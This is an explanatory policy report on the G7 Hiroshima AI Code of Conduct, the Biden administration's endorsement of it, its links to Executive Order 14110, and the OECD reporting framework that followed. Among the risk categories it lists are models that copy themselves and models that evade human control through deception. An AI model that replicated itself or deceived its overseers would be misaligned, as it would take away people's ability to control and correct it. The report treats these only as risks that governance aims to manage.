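# The Biden White House's October 2023 endorsement of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code of Conduct

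## The G7 code and what the United States promised on 30 October 2023

The Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems (the Code) is a voluntary list of 11 actions for organisations that build the most capable AI systems. On 30 October 2023, President Biden and the other G7 leaders welcomed the Code and a shorter companion text of 11 principles (the Guiding Principles) in a joint statement (the leaders' statement). Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main domestic measure on AI, the same day.

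The G7, or Group of Seven, is an informal group of rich democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. The presidency rotates each year. The group has no permanent staff, so for longer projects it relies on the staff of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris. OECD members had agreed on a set of AI Principles in 2019.

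### From the Hiroshima summit to an agreed text

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023 and hosted the leaders' summit in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May, half a year after the release of ChatGPT. Biden briefed the other leaders on a White House meeting earlier that month with executives from Google, Microsoft and other AI companies, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *G7 summit calls for international AI standards*. In paragraph 38 of the G7's *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G-7) Nations Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué* (2023), the leaders told their ministers to set up a "Hiroshima AI process", in which a working group would discuss generative AI by the end of the year in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), another intergovernmental forum. The suggested topics included copyright and disinformation, but not a code of conduct.

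That idea came through the EU-US Trade and Technology Council. At the council's meeting in Luleå, Sweden, on 31 May, the EU's technology chief, Margrethe Vestager, said she expected a draft voluntary code "within weeks", as Reuters' *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (2023) reported. The US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, explained that governments almost always need time to work out how to legislate for a new technology, and that voluntary codes could help in the meantime, in remarks quoted in Science|Business' *EU and US hatch transatlantic plan to rein in ChatGPT*. The law firm Covington's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* reported that the plan was to put the draft before G7 leaders as a joint transatlantic proposal.

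Japan then led the drafting. Yoichi Iida, an official at Japan's communications ministry, chaired the working group (Iida, 2024, *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI*). Tokyo's timetable, set out in the consultancy Access Partnership's *Japan's plan for the G7 AI Hiroshima Process*, called for a draft code to reach digital ministers in September, followed by an outside consultation in October and a final report to leaders in November or December. Ministers agreed draft principles for consultation, and the European Commission's survey on them stayed open until 20 October, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Commission gathers views on G7 Guiding Principles on generative Artificial Intelligence*. The final texts were published on 30 October, ahead of schedule. Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023) reports, citing government circles, that agreement came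 while Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, was in the United States to coordinate on AI.

Brussels and Washington each described the outcome as an extension of their own policy. In the European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the texts reflected "EU values". The US State Department's *U.S. Leads Global Efforts in AI Governance and Trust* (2024), part of its international digital strategy, says the United States took the voluntary safety promises that 15 AI companies had made to the White House in summer and autumn 2023 and "internationalized and expanded" them through the Japanese-led process. Both accounts can be true because the text was jointly negotiated, but the American one matters more here because it means the administration regarded the Code as partly its own work, not just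 a Japanese initiative it had agreed to support.

### The 11 actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* covers "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models (large models that can be adapted to many tasks) and generative AI. It sets no technical threshold, such as an amount of computing power, for deciding which systems qualify. Under the code, developers should apply the actions it lists in proportion to risk, but it provides no scale for doing so.

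Three of the actions concern risk management. Under action 1, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release, using internal and independent external tests. One method is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm. The tests should take place at several checkpoints, in secure environments, and developers should document them. Action 1 also has the most concrete passage in the Code, a list of the risks that deserve attention:

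- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including for non-state actors
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- dangers to health and safety, including from systems that control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harmful bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
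- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- a chain reaction from a single event that could affect a whole city or field of activity

Under Action 2, developers should continue this work after release by monitoring for misuse and incidents and, for example, offering cash rewards to outsiders who report flaws. Action 5 adds written policies on governance and risk, which developers should disclose and keep up to date.

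Actions 3 and 4 deal with disclosure. Under Action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. The report should detail the safety, security and human-rights evaluations, the system's capacities and performance limits, an assessment of its effects on society, and the red-teaming results. Under Action 4, developers should share information "as appropriate" with each other and with governments, such as evaluation reports and details of attempts to get round safeguards, with protection for intellectual property.

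Under action 6, developers should secure their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and insider threats. Under action 7, they should build watermarks or similar tools, where technically feasible, so that people can recognise AI-generated content. Actions 8 to 11 are looser. Developers should prioritise research on reducing risk (action 8) and AI for problems such as climate change, health and education (action 9). Action 10 encourages work on international technical standards, and action 11 covers data quality, personal data and copyright.

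The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* has the same 11 headings as the Code, with a few sentences under each. It leaves out most of the Code's detail, including the list of risks and the contents of the transparency report. But it is firmer on training data, calling for "appropriate transparency of training datasets", while under action 11 of the Code transparency is only one of the measures that "could" be appropriate. The Guiding Principles also still contain a commitment to write a code of conduct, which was left over from the draft stage and already out of date on the day of publication.

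### What the governments undertook

The G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) is three paragraphs long and uses verbs that imply different levels of commitment. Leaders "welcome" the Code and the Guiding Principles, which in diplomatic usage signals approval without committing a government to anything further. They "call on" developers "to commit to the application of" the Code, which is a request to companies. The governments take on work themselves where the leaders "instruct" their ministers to speed up work on a Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework by the end of 2023, and to consult governments, academics, civil society and companies inside and outside the G7. The leaders also "ask" for a work plan by the end of the year for advancing the process further.

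The Code was finished before the larger framework it was to be part of. The European Commission's *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) lists the framework's four parts: an analysis of the risks and opportunities of generative AI, guiding principles for everyone who handles AI (developers or not), the Code itself, and joint projects on tools and good practice.

In their statement, the leaders also promised that both documents "will be reviewed and updated as necessary", with consultation, so that they keep up with the technology. The same words appear in the Code's preamble. They name nobody responsible and set no date or interval, and "as necessary" leaves the governments to judge when an update is needed. A government could decide every year that no update was needed without breaking the promise as written.

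The most consequential undertaking appears in the preamble to the Code and again in the Guiding Principles, but not in the leaders' statement. The governments "commit to develop proposals", in consultation with the OECD, GPAI and others, for monitoring tools and mechanisms to help organisations "stay accountable" for carrying out the actions. "Commit" is the strongest verb the governments apply to their own future conduct in the three documents, but they commit only to developing proposals and do not say that they will adopt them, or when. VentureBeat reported a stronger commitment that day, saying the group had committed to introducing monitoring tools "to hold organizations accountable".

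The next sentence of the preamble is even weaker. It encourages organisations to contribute good practice in support of effective monitoring mechanisms, "which we may explore to develop". "May explore" promises nothing, which seems inconsistent with the previous sentence. The sensible reading is that the governments owe the proposals, but a working monitoring system is only a possibility.

The evidence suggests that the United States did make the monitoring promise. A strict reader could say that Biden approved of the Code without taking on its promises, because he joined a statement that "welcomed" it and the preamble does not name who "we" are. However, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) presents both the Code and the Guiding Principles as attachments, and the European Commission described the Principles, which contain the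 identical sentence, as "adopted by the leaders". The preamble also distinguishes "we" from the organisations it calls on, so "we" could not plausibly mean anyone but the leaders.

Two other passages in the preamble limit what anyone can demand of Washington. Under the first, "different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches" to implementing the actions, so the EU could legislate while the United States relied on voluntary promises, and both would be consistent with the text. Under the second, organisations should follow the Code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", which implies that rules are expected but does not commit governments to pass any. The documents also do not require governments to report on their own conduct to the OECD or anyone else.

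Most of the Code uses "should" and "are encouraged to" for developers, but in places the wording is that organisations "commit", for example to devote attention to the listed risks and to invest in tools that reduce them. No organisation had signed the Code, so those sentences could only describe what a developer would take on if it later chose to endorse it. The text has no procedure for doing so.

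### Why none of it is law

The G7 calls the Code "voluntary guidance" and "a living document". It is neither a treaty, which under the US Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, nor a binding executive agreement, which a president can conclude without that vote. Both need parties that intend to bind themselves, and the Code has no parties, signature page, date of entry into force or procedure for disputes. The only "must" in it applies to states, which "must abide by their obligations under international human rights law", and those obligations already existed.

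The endorsement also creates no legal duties inside the United States. Companies' legal duties there come from statutes, regulations made under them, or the courts, and welcoming a text at the G7 produces none of these. A developer that ignores action 3 and publishes no transparency report breaks no law by doing so, and nobody could sue the administration for failing to produce its monitoring proposals. The endorsement is a political commitment, and breaking it would embarrass the administration before allies and critics.

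Europe's position differed only because EU legislators were finalising a separate law, the AI Act. The European Commission presented the Code as an international complement to the Act's binding rules. The G7 has not made the Code binding since. In June 2025 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, was still urging leaders to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law, according to its *Hiroshima AI Process*. A year later The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* described the G7's output on AI as principles and codes of conduct "but no enforceable regulation".

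### The White House's support and the first reactions

Biden mentioned the Code once that day, in a single clause near the end of a speech about the domestic order. The White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023) places him in the East Room at about 2:50 p.m. After saying that the United States would keep working with allies and the United Nations, he added the G7, which he said had just produced the "first-ever international code of conduct" for developing AI safely. He then asked Congress for legislation. "First-ever" is fair for a code aimed at the developers of advanced AI, though the Code builds on the OECD's broader principles, which were four years older. Vice President Kamala Harris, who introduced him, did not mention the Code, but said the administration intended its domestic actions to "serve as a model for international action".

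Apart from that remark, American support took the form of the joint statement. Neither the White House nor the State or Commerce Department appears to have issued a separate statement on the Code that day. *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct* (Crouse, 2023) quotes a "White House statement", but the words come from the leaders' statement. The Commission issued its own press release, in which von der Leyen urged developers to "sign and implement" the Code as soon as possible. The release also said that the first signatories would be announced "in the near future", a prediction the G7 leaders had not made.

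Early opinion was divided over how much a voluntary text could do. A Reuters report, carried by TechCentral on 29 October and based on a G7 document, said the Code would "set a landmark" for how major countries govern AI. Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) called it the first concrete guidance for AI companies in the G7 countries. The American developer Inflection AI backed the Code at once. Its statement *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* praised the Code for extending the promises made at the White House in July beyond the United States.

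The critics mostly complained of vagueness. The research firm Forrester's *The G7 AI Guidelines* called them "long on good intentions" and short on detail. In *G7 Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct on Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells thought the general declarations added little to existing norms, and objected that the text merely encouraged protection of privacy and intellectual property, which are already matters of law. He valued the Code's more specific parts, such as the list of risks and the contents of the transparency reports. But he thought it telling that the EU and the UK could both support the same text despite their nearly opposite approaches to regulation. That seems right, and it applies to the United States as well, because a code that fits every member's existing policy does not require any of them to change it.

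A few months later the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*. The study judged the 11 actions "too vague for AI developers to subscribe to or implement" without further work. It also reported that American officials had found the G7's work substantive and helpful to their own regulatory efforts. The Japanese government helped pay for the study, which makes the criticism more striking than the praise.

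### The promises that can be checked

As one of the G7 governments, the United States has five undertakings. This count excludes the call on developers to commit to the Code, because it is a request, and the response to it depends on the companies. It also excludes the monitoring system that governments "may explore".

1. **Policy framework.** Ministers would speed up work on the Comprehensive Policy Framework, including joint projects, by the end of 2023 (leaders' statement).
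2. **Work plan.** Ministers would draw up a plan for advancing the Hiroshima AI Process by the end of 2023 (leaders' statement).
3. **Outreach.** Ministers would consult governments, academics, civil society and companies, including those in developing and emerging economies (leaders' statement, with no separate deadline).
4. **Monitoring.** Governments would develop proposals for tools and mechanisms to help organisations stay accountable for applying the Code, in consultation with the OECD, GPAI and others (preamble to the Code and Guiding Principles, no deadline).
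5. **Review.** Governments would review the Code and the Guiding Principles and update them "as necessary", with outside consultation (leaders' statement and preamble to the Code, no deadline).

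## How the code was tied to Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 and the Code were released on the same day, but the Order does not mention the Code. Both are connected to voluntary commitments that 15 AI companies made to the White House in July and September 2023. Much of the Code's wording comes from those commitments, and Biden used the Order to direct American diplomats to seek foreign support for similar ones. He also legally required some developers to report to the government, whereas the Code is voluntary. President Trump revoked the Order less than 15 months later.

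### What the companies promised

Seven companies made the commitments on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Most of the 15 are American, but Cohere is Canadian and Stability AI is British.

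The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text. It has eight commitments, and each has a counterpart among the Code's 11 actions, given here in brackets:

1. Test new models before major releases, using red-teaming by the company's own staff and by outside experts (action 1).
2. Share information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards (action 4).
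3. Protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders (action 6).
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws (action 2).
5. Develop watermarks or similar tools that show when audio or visual content is AI-generated (action 7).
6. Publish reports on the capabilities, limits and appropriate uses of every significant new model (action 3).
7. Prioritise research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy (action 8).
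8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer (action 9).

The commitments that concern particular models cover only generative models more powerful overall than any on the market in July 2023, when the leading ones included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. They therefore exclude products the companies were already selling. The text has no penalties or inspections. The companies said they intended to follow it until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The White House called it "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and in September officials described the commitments as "an important bridge to government action".

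The administration had the G7 in mind from the start. In the July text, it promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". According to the accompanying fact sheet, reproduced in full in AGORA's database of AI policies as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the United States wanted the commitments to "support and complement" Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima process. Officials had already consulted 20 governments about them, including the other six G7 countries.

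### How much of the wording carried over

The G7 drafters copied whole phrases as well as subjects. Both texts call for tests of how a system could help people find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and both add that such abilities could have "useful defensive applications and might be appropriate to include in a system". Both call for a "robust insider threat detection program", as strong as the protection a company gives its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". Both also say that data attached to AI-generated content should identify the service or model that made it, but need not identify the user.

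The Code also oddly uses "commit" for organisations that had signed nothing, probably because its drafters adapted the American text without changing every verb. In the July text, companies were making commitments, and the explanation of each one begins "Companies making this commitment". A paragraph in Action 1 of the Code similarly refers to "Organizations making these commitments".

The Code differs in substance from the July commitments in some places, with both additions and omissions. Three of its actions have no commitment of their own in the July text: written governance and risk policies (action 5), international technical standards (action 10), and data quality, personal data and copyright (action 11). The Code's list of risks is also longer. The July list, which the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) carried over for the September signatories, includes biological,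 chemical and radiological weapons but leaves out nuclear weapons, disinformation and chain reactions from a single event.

But some of the promises became weaker in the Code. In July the companies committed to setting up rewards for people who report flaws, or to including AI in their existing reward schemes. Under action 2 of the Code, organisations are only "encouraged to consider" such measures. The Code also calls for watermarking only where it is "technically feasible", a condition absent from the watermarking promise in the American text.

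### An American export or a joint text?

The State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* of May 2024 says the United States took the commitments international through the G7, and the shared wording supports this. All eight commitments reappear in the Code, often with the same examples, and the drafters added to them. Inflection AI, which had signed the commitments, described the relationship in much the same way on the day the Code came out.

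Timing is the first of three reasons not to treat the Code simply as an American export. American and European officials were publicly discussing a voluntary code on 31 May, seven weeks before the companies made their July commitments at the White House, so the idea of a code cannot have come from those commitments, even if much of the wording did.

Second, the Code has other acknowledged sources. According to its text, it builds on the OECD AI Principles; the text does not mention the White House commitments. It also refers companies to United Nations and OECD standards on responsible business. In their joint statement, the G7 (2023) leaders credited the work of their ministers, including a ministerial statement of 7 September. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and Next Steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, treat the Code as an integral part of a policy package agreed jointly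 by the G7 members, and see the package as a promising sign of international alignment.

Third, the White House said in September that it had consulted the 20 governments "in developing these commitments". Officials from Tokyo, London, Paris and elsewhere may have influenced the American text before they saw it again in the G7. How much they changed it is not public.

Still, the OECD principles are too broad to have supplied the Code's instructions on model weights, watermarks or self-replicating models. Most of those came from the July text. The other members' influence is probably clearest in the additions on personal data and copyright, where the EU already had detailed laws. The State Department's claim therefore fairly describes most of what developers are supposed to do under the Code, but it leaves out how much of the surrounding framework came from elsewhere. The claim also covers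 only voluntary promises. The G7 did not adopt the compulsory part of American policy, which was in the Order.

### What the Order says about the Code

A search of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) finds no instance of "G7", "G-7", "Hiroshima" or "code of conduct", and no mention of the OECD.

The passage in the order that comes closest to the Code is section 11(a)(ii), which directs the Secretary of State to lead efforts towards "a strong international framework" for AI, partly by encouraging allies "to support voluntary commitments similar to those that United States companies have made". The Code closely fits that description, but it was already finished when Biden signed the order, so the instruction could only cover promoting it. The passage sets no deadline for doing so, whereas the next subsection, on technical standards, gives the Commerce Department 270 days to produce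 a plan.

The State Department said in its 2024 strategy that it was still working to broaden acceptance of the Code among countries and companies outside the G7, but it did not present this as a task under the Order. The strategy describes the Code as an outgrowth of the companies' promises and discusses the Order separately, as the source of other tasks such as a handbook on AI in developing countries.

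Only the publicity for the Order officially links it to the Code. The White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the fact sheet for the signing, says that the day's actions "support and complement Japan's leadership of the G-7 Hiroshima Process". The same sentence gives equal weight to Britain's AI summit, India's chairmanship of GPAI and talks at the United Nations. A fact sheet has no legal force. The Order did not require any agency to apply the Code, and none of its provisions depended on it.

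### The two texts compared

The Code and the Order nevertheless cover much of the same ground.

| Subject | What developers should do under the Code | What the Order required |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test systems before and after release, using internal and independent testers (action 1) | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to write red-teaming guidelines within 270 days (section 4.1). Some developers had to give their results to the government (section 4.2(a)) |
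| Model weights | Secure them against theft and insider threats (action 6) | The same developers had to tell the government who held the weights and how they protected them (section 4.2(a)) |
| Content labelling | Build watermarking or similar tools where feasible (action 7) | The Commerce Department had to report on available methods within 240 days and then write guidance (section 4.5) |
| Technical standards | Help to develop international standards and use them where appropriate (action 10) | The Commerce Department had to plan international work on standards within 270 days (section 11(b)) |
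| Public reports | Publish a report on every significant new release (action 3) | No equivalent for companies |

Most rows of the table pair a recommendation to companies in the Code with an instruction to a government department in the order. Of the order's sections in the table, only 4.2(a) placed duties on AI developers. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Biden said in his signing speech that governments had used the law in wartime and to develop COVID vaccines.

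The duty applied to developers of a "dual-use foundation model". The Order defines this as a general-purpose model, trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters. The model must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health and safety. Such tasks include helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

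That definition is hard to apply in advance, since nobody knows exactly what a model can do before training it. The Order therefore set a provisional, measurable threshold, which the Code lacks. Until the Commerce Department chose its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The Order also required reporting of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster with that capacity would take about 11 and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

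Companies above the threshold had to report their training plans, security measures and red-teaming results. Until NIST finished its guidelines, those results had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. All of these are also on the July list and in the Code.

The Code and the Order differ mainly in who receives the information. Under the Code, developers should publish their findings so that customers and outside researchers can read them, whereas the Order required developers to give their findings to the federal government but not to publish them. Outsiders cannot check findings that only the government receives, but developers can give a government details that would be dangerous to publish. The July commitment on public reports made an exception for such details.

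The Order also did less than Biden suggested. In his White House speech he said it would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used", and share "independent test results". Section 4.2(a) contains no approval step, gives officials no power to stop a release, and does not require independent testing. For the period before NIST's guidelines, it covers only "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a company that had run no tests would have had no results to share. The Code, though voluntary, is more demanding on this point, because developers are supposed to carry out tests, with independent testers involved.

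### The reporting rule and the revocation

The Order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose the reporting duty. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed permanent rule on 11 September 2024, more than seven months after that deadline. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have added AI developers and owners of large computing clusters to the bureau's existing regulations for surveying industry. Companies would have had to report every quarter and answer the bureau's follow-up questions, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The bureau took public comments until 11 October.

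Less than three weeks later, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that federal agencies had completed, on schedule, all of the more than 100 actions the Order set for its first year. For the reporting duty, that can be true only in a limited sense, because the rule was still a proposal. Any reports the department had received by then presumably came in under its older survey powers.

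Trump revoked the Order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists it as defunct. The bureau had not issued a final rule before the revocation, and none appears to have followed. Steptoe explained that the proposal rested mainly on the Order and the Defense Production Act. The revocation removed the instruction to use the Act this way but did not change the Act itself, so a later president could try to do the same.

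The loss mattered most for the reporting duty because that duty was continuous. Agencies could finish a one-off study or set of guidelines while the Order was in force, but companies were supposed to keep reporting for as long as they built models above the threshold. Section 11(a)(ii), which instructed the Secretary of State to seek foreign support for voluntary commitments, also lapsed.

None of this affected the Code, a joint text of the G7 governments that the Order had neither created nor adopted. An executive order is a president's instruction to his own administration, and a successor can cancel it with a signature, but withdrawing American support for the Code would have taken a separate decision. The revocation was also consistent with the Code, whose preamble allows each jurisdiction to choose its own approach. The White House commitments did not end with the Order either, because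 the regulations meant to replace them had never come into force.

The United States had therefore lost the nearest thing it had to a binding federal version of the Code. A developer whose model crossed the 10²⁶ threshold no longer had to give the government its test results under the Order. It was still expected to publish them under action 3 of the Code, but doing so was voluntary.

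## What the US government did to set up reporting to the OECD

In October 2023 the G7 governments promised proposals for monitoring how companies apply the Code. Fifteen months later the OECD opened the reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire in which companies describe what they do. The US government helped set up this system, and almost all of its visible contribution was agreeing to joint G7 texts. It does not fill in the questionnaire itself and is not required to report to the OECD.

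### From a proposal to a questionnaire

On 1 December 2023 the G7 digital ministers met online and endorsed the Comprehensive Policy Framework and the work plan that the leaders had requested, a month before both were due (G7, 2023). They extended the Guiding Principles to everyone who handles AI and added a twelfth principle, on digital literacy and responsible use, but did not change the Code. In the work plan they repeated the monitoring promise almost unchanged, as part of their planned work for 2024 under Italy's presidency. They also planned a website listing organisations that commit to the Code.

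Biden and the other leaders endorsed the framework and the work plan five days later, in the G7's *Joint Statement* (2023). Most of the statement is about Ukraine, the Middle East and the world economy, and AI comes near the end. The leaders repeated that policies on AI "may vary across G7 members".

Italy took over the G7 presidency in January 2024. In the Trento declaration of 15 March, G7 ministers moved from proposing a monitoring system to planning one. The relevant annex, *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*, set out their plan to "identify, develop, and introduce" suitable tools with the OECD's support. The tools were meant to encourage accountability and to help governments understand the "impact and effectiveness" of the Code. The second purpose is much harder to achieve because governments would need to know whether the Code had changed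 what companies do, which they cannot establish from companies' descriptions of their own practices.

A working group of G7 officials then asked the OECD to design the system, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), which reproduces a summary by the Italian presidency. At the Apulia summit in June 2024, Biden and the other G7 leaders reaffirmed that they would develop a reporting framework with the OECD. By then the United States had agreed to the plan at every level of the G7, but none of these documents identifies a separate American contribution.

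The role of American companies is better documented. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* names 17 organisations on the task force that advised on the questionnaire, and eight of them belong to American groups: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The only American participants the OECD names are companies, several of which later answered the questionnaire themselves. France's national metrology laboratory is on the list, but its American counterpart, NIST, is not. Governments had their own channel through the working group, so NIST's absence does not prove that the US government stayed out of the drafting.

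### The pilot and the launch

The OECD (2024) announced a trial of the draft questionnaire in July. According to the Italian presidency, 20 organisations from 10 countries took part between 9 July and 6 September 2024, though the ministers later gave the starting date as 19 July. The participants included developers of advanced AI, start-ups, research institutions and firms that audit AI systems. The United States is among the 10 countries, so at least one American organisation took part, but this does not show that the government did. France and Italy are not among the 10, although Italy was chairing the work.

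The OECD presented the pilot results to G7 members on 18 September. According to the UK government's overview, four tasks remained: comparing the questionnaire with existing ones to avoid duplication, shortening it, building an online form and designing a brand for participating organisations. On 15 October, ministers meeting in Cernobbio, Italy, discussed the pilot and resolved to finish the framework by the end of the year. The Biden administration also joined the ministers' statement.

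The reporting framework launched on 7 February 2025, about five weeks late and 18 days after Trump returned to office. The OECD hosted the launch with the French government, and its invitation, *Launch of the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025), credits the Japanese and Italian presidencies. In its press release, the OECD (2025) quoted its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, but no government officials. Thirteen companies, six of them American, had already pledged to report, and the OECD asked for the first reports by 15 April.

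The launch is poor evidence of whether the new administration supported or opposed the reporting, because the other governments and the OECD had nearly finished the work before Trump took office. Nothing suggests that American officials tried to stop it.

### What the Trump administration signed and what it wrote

At the June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, G7 members agreed to six joint statements, including one on AI, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders sign joint statements on critical minerals, AI* (2025). The University of Toronto's G7 Research Group described Trump as "fully on board" with the AI statement and counted 47 commitments in it. The G7 leaders planned to build on the work of the Japanese and Italian presidencies. The last line of an annex about small businesses also included a plan to "raise awareness" of the reporting framework.

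That promise is modest, and the statement containing it is mostly about getting more people to use AI. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, wrote that the governance of leading AI models was "mostly absent" from the summit. The G7 also changed its wording. In 2023 and 2024 the governments had called for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but at Kananaskis they called for "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" AI, and ministers kept the new wording in their later declarations. The change suits an administration that wanted less talk of AI safety, though the texts do not record who asked for it.

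Five weeks after the summit, the administration published its own policy, *America's AI Action Plan*, which has international diplomacy and security as one of its three pillars. The full text, copied in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), includes a passage on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. There the administration lists the OECD, the G7, the United Nations and others as bodies that have proposed ways of governing AI. It objects that "too many of these efforts" have favoured burdensome regulation or vague "codes of conduct" with cultural agendas that do not fit American values, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies.

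The plan never mentions the Hiroshima AI Process or the Code, but its complaint about codes of conduct from the G7 and the OECD seems to include this one. The plan also calls for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. The Code lists disinformation and harmful bias among its risks and asks developers to help with the climate crisis, so the White House would probably object to parts of it for the same reasons.

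But other parts of the Code would easily meet the administration's standards. The administration also planned for federal experts to test leading models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which are at the top of the Code's list of risks. It did not propose leaving the bodies it criticised, but wanted the State and Commerce Departments to use America's position in them to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation and American values. Most likely, the White House disliked this type of document but had made no decision about the Code itself.

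The United States continued to support the reporting framework. In the Montréal declaration of 9 December 2025 (G7, 2025), G7 ministers recognised the framework's role in "facilitating user trust" and encouraged the OECD to make it easier to take part, including through guidance on understanding the published reports. The declaration contains no reservation or separate American statement.

A companion document, *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, published by Canada's industry ministry, ISED, sets out what each member was doing to speed up the use of AI. The American entry covers the Action Plan, several executive orders and the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science. No member's entry mentions the Hiroshima AI Process, not even Japan's, so its absence from the American entry is little evidence of American neglect. The ministry dealt with trust in AI separately and credited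 Canada's presidency with that work.

The G7 praised the reporting framework most warmly under France's presidency. In Paris on 29 May 2026, the G7 (2026) ministers commended a revised version and called it a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for making companies' approaches to risk more consistent. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026) lists the United States among the participants, and Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) names it as one of the seven countries that agreed the declaration. US agreement is a little surprising, because Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* had noted that Trump's White House, unlike Biden's, had not expressed support for "multistakeholder" governance, in which companies and civil society take part alongside governments.

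The Paris declaration, however, does not mention the Code, and it leaves the words "Code of Conduct" out of the reporting framework's name. The Kananaskis and Montréal texts used those words only in that name. The administration has put its name to three joint texts that support reporting, while its own plan attacks codes of conduct in general terms. It does not appear to have endorsed or rejected the Code by name in any statement of its own, whereas Biden's State Department promoted the Code in May 2024.

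### A new questionnaire for an old code

The OECD started the revision that ministers commended in Paris. In March 2026 it posted a notice on the page for its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, inviting companies to try a simpler version 2.0. Organisations from seven countries tested it, and the OECD launched it on 28 May at an event run by Tech7, one of the outside groups that contribute to the G7's work. The United States had joined the request in Montréal for easier participation, and it joined in commending the revision in Paris the day after the launch, but there is no sign that it led the revision.

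Version 2.0 distinguishes between model developers, application developers and organisations that only deploy AI, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role (OECD, 2026). It also takes account of agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and lets organisations cite tools from an OECD catalogue. The OECD's next analysis could include answers from organisations that reported by 1 September 2026.

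The main aim was to attract small and medium-sized businesses. The OECD (2026) wrote in its press release that more than 50 companies had pledged to complete the new version. That is far more than the 13 in February 2025, but the figures measure different things. The Code is for organisations that develop the most advanced systems, and a small company that uses someone else's model can do little to carry out most of its actions. Reports from such companies may be useful to their customers, but governments cannot use them to learn whether the leading developers are following the Code.

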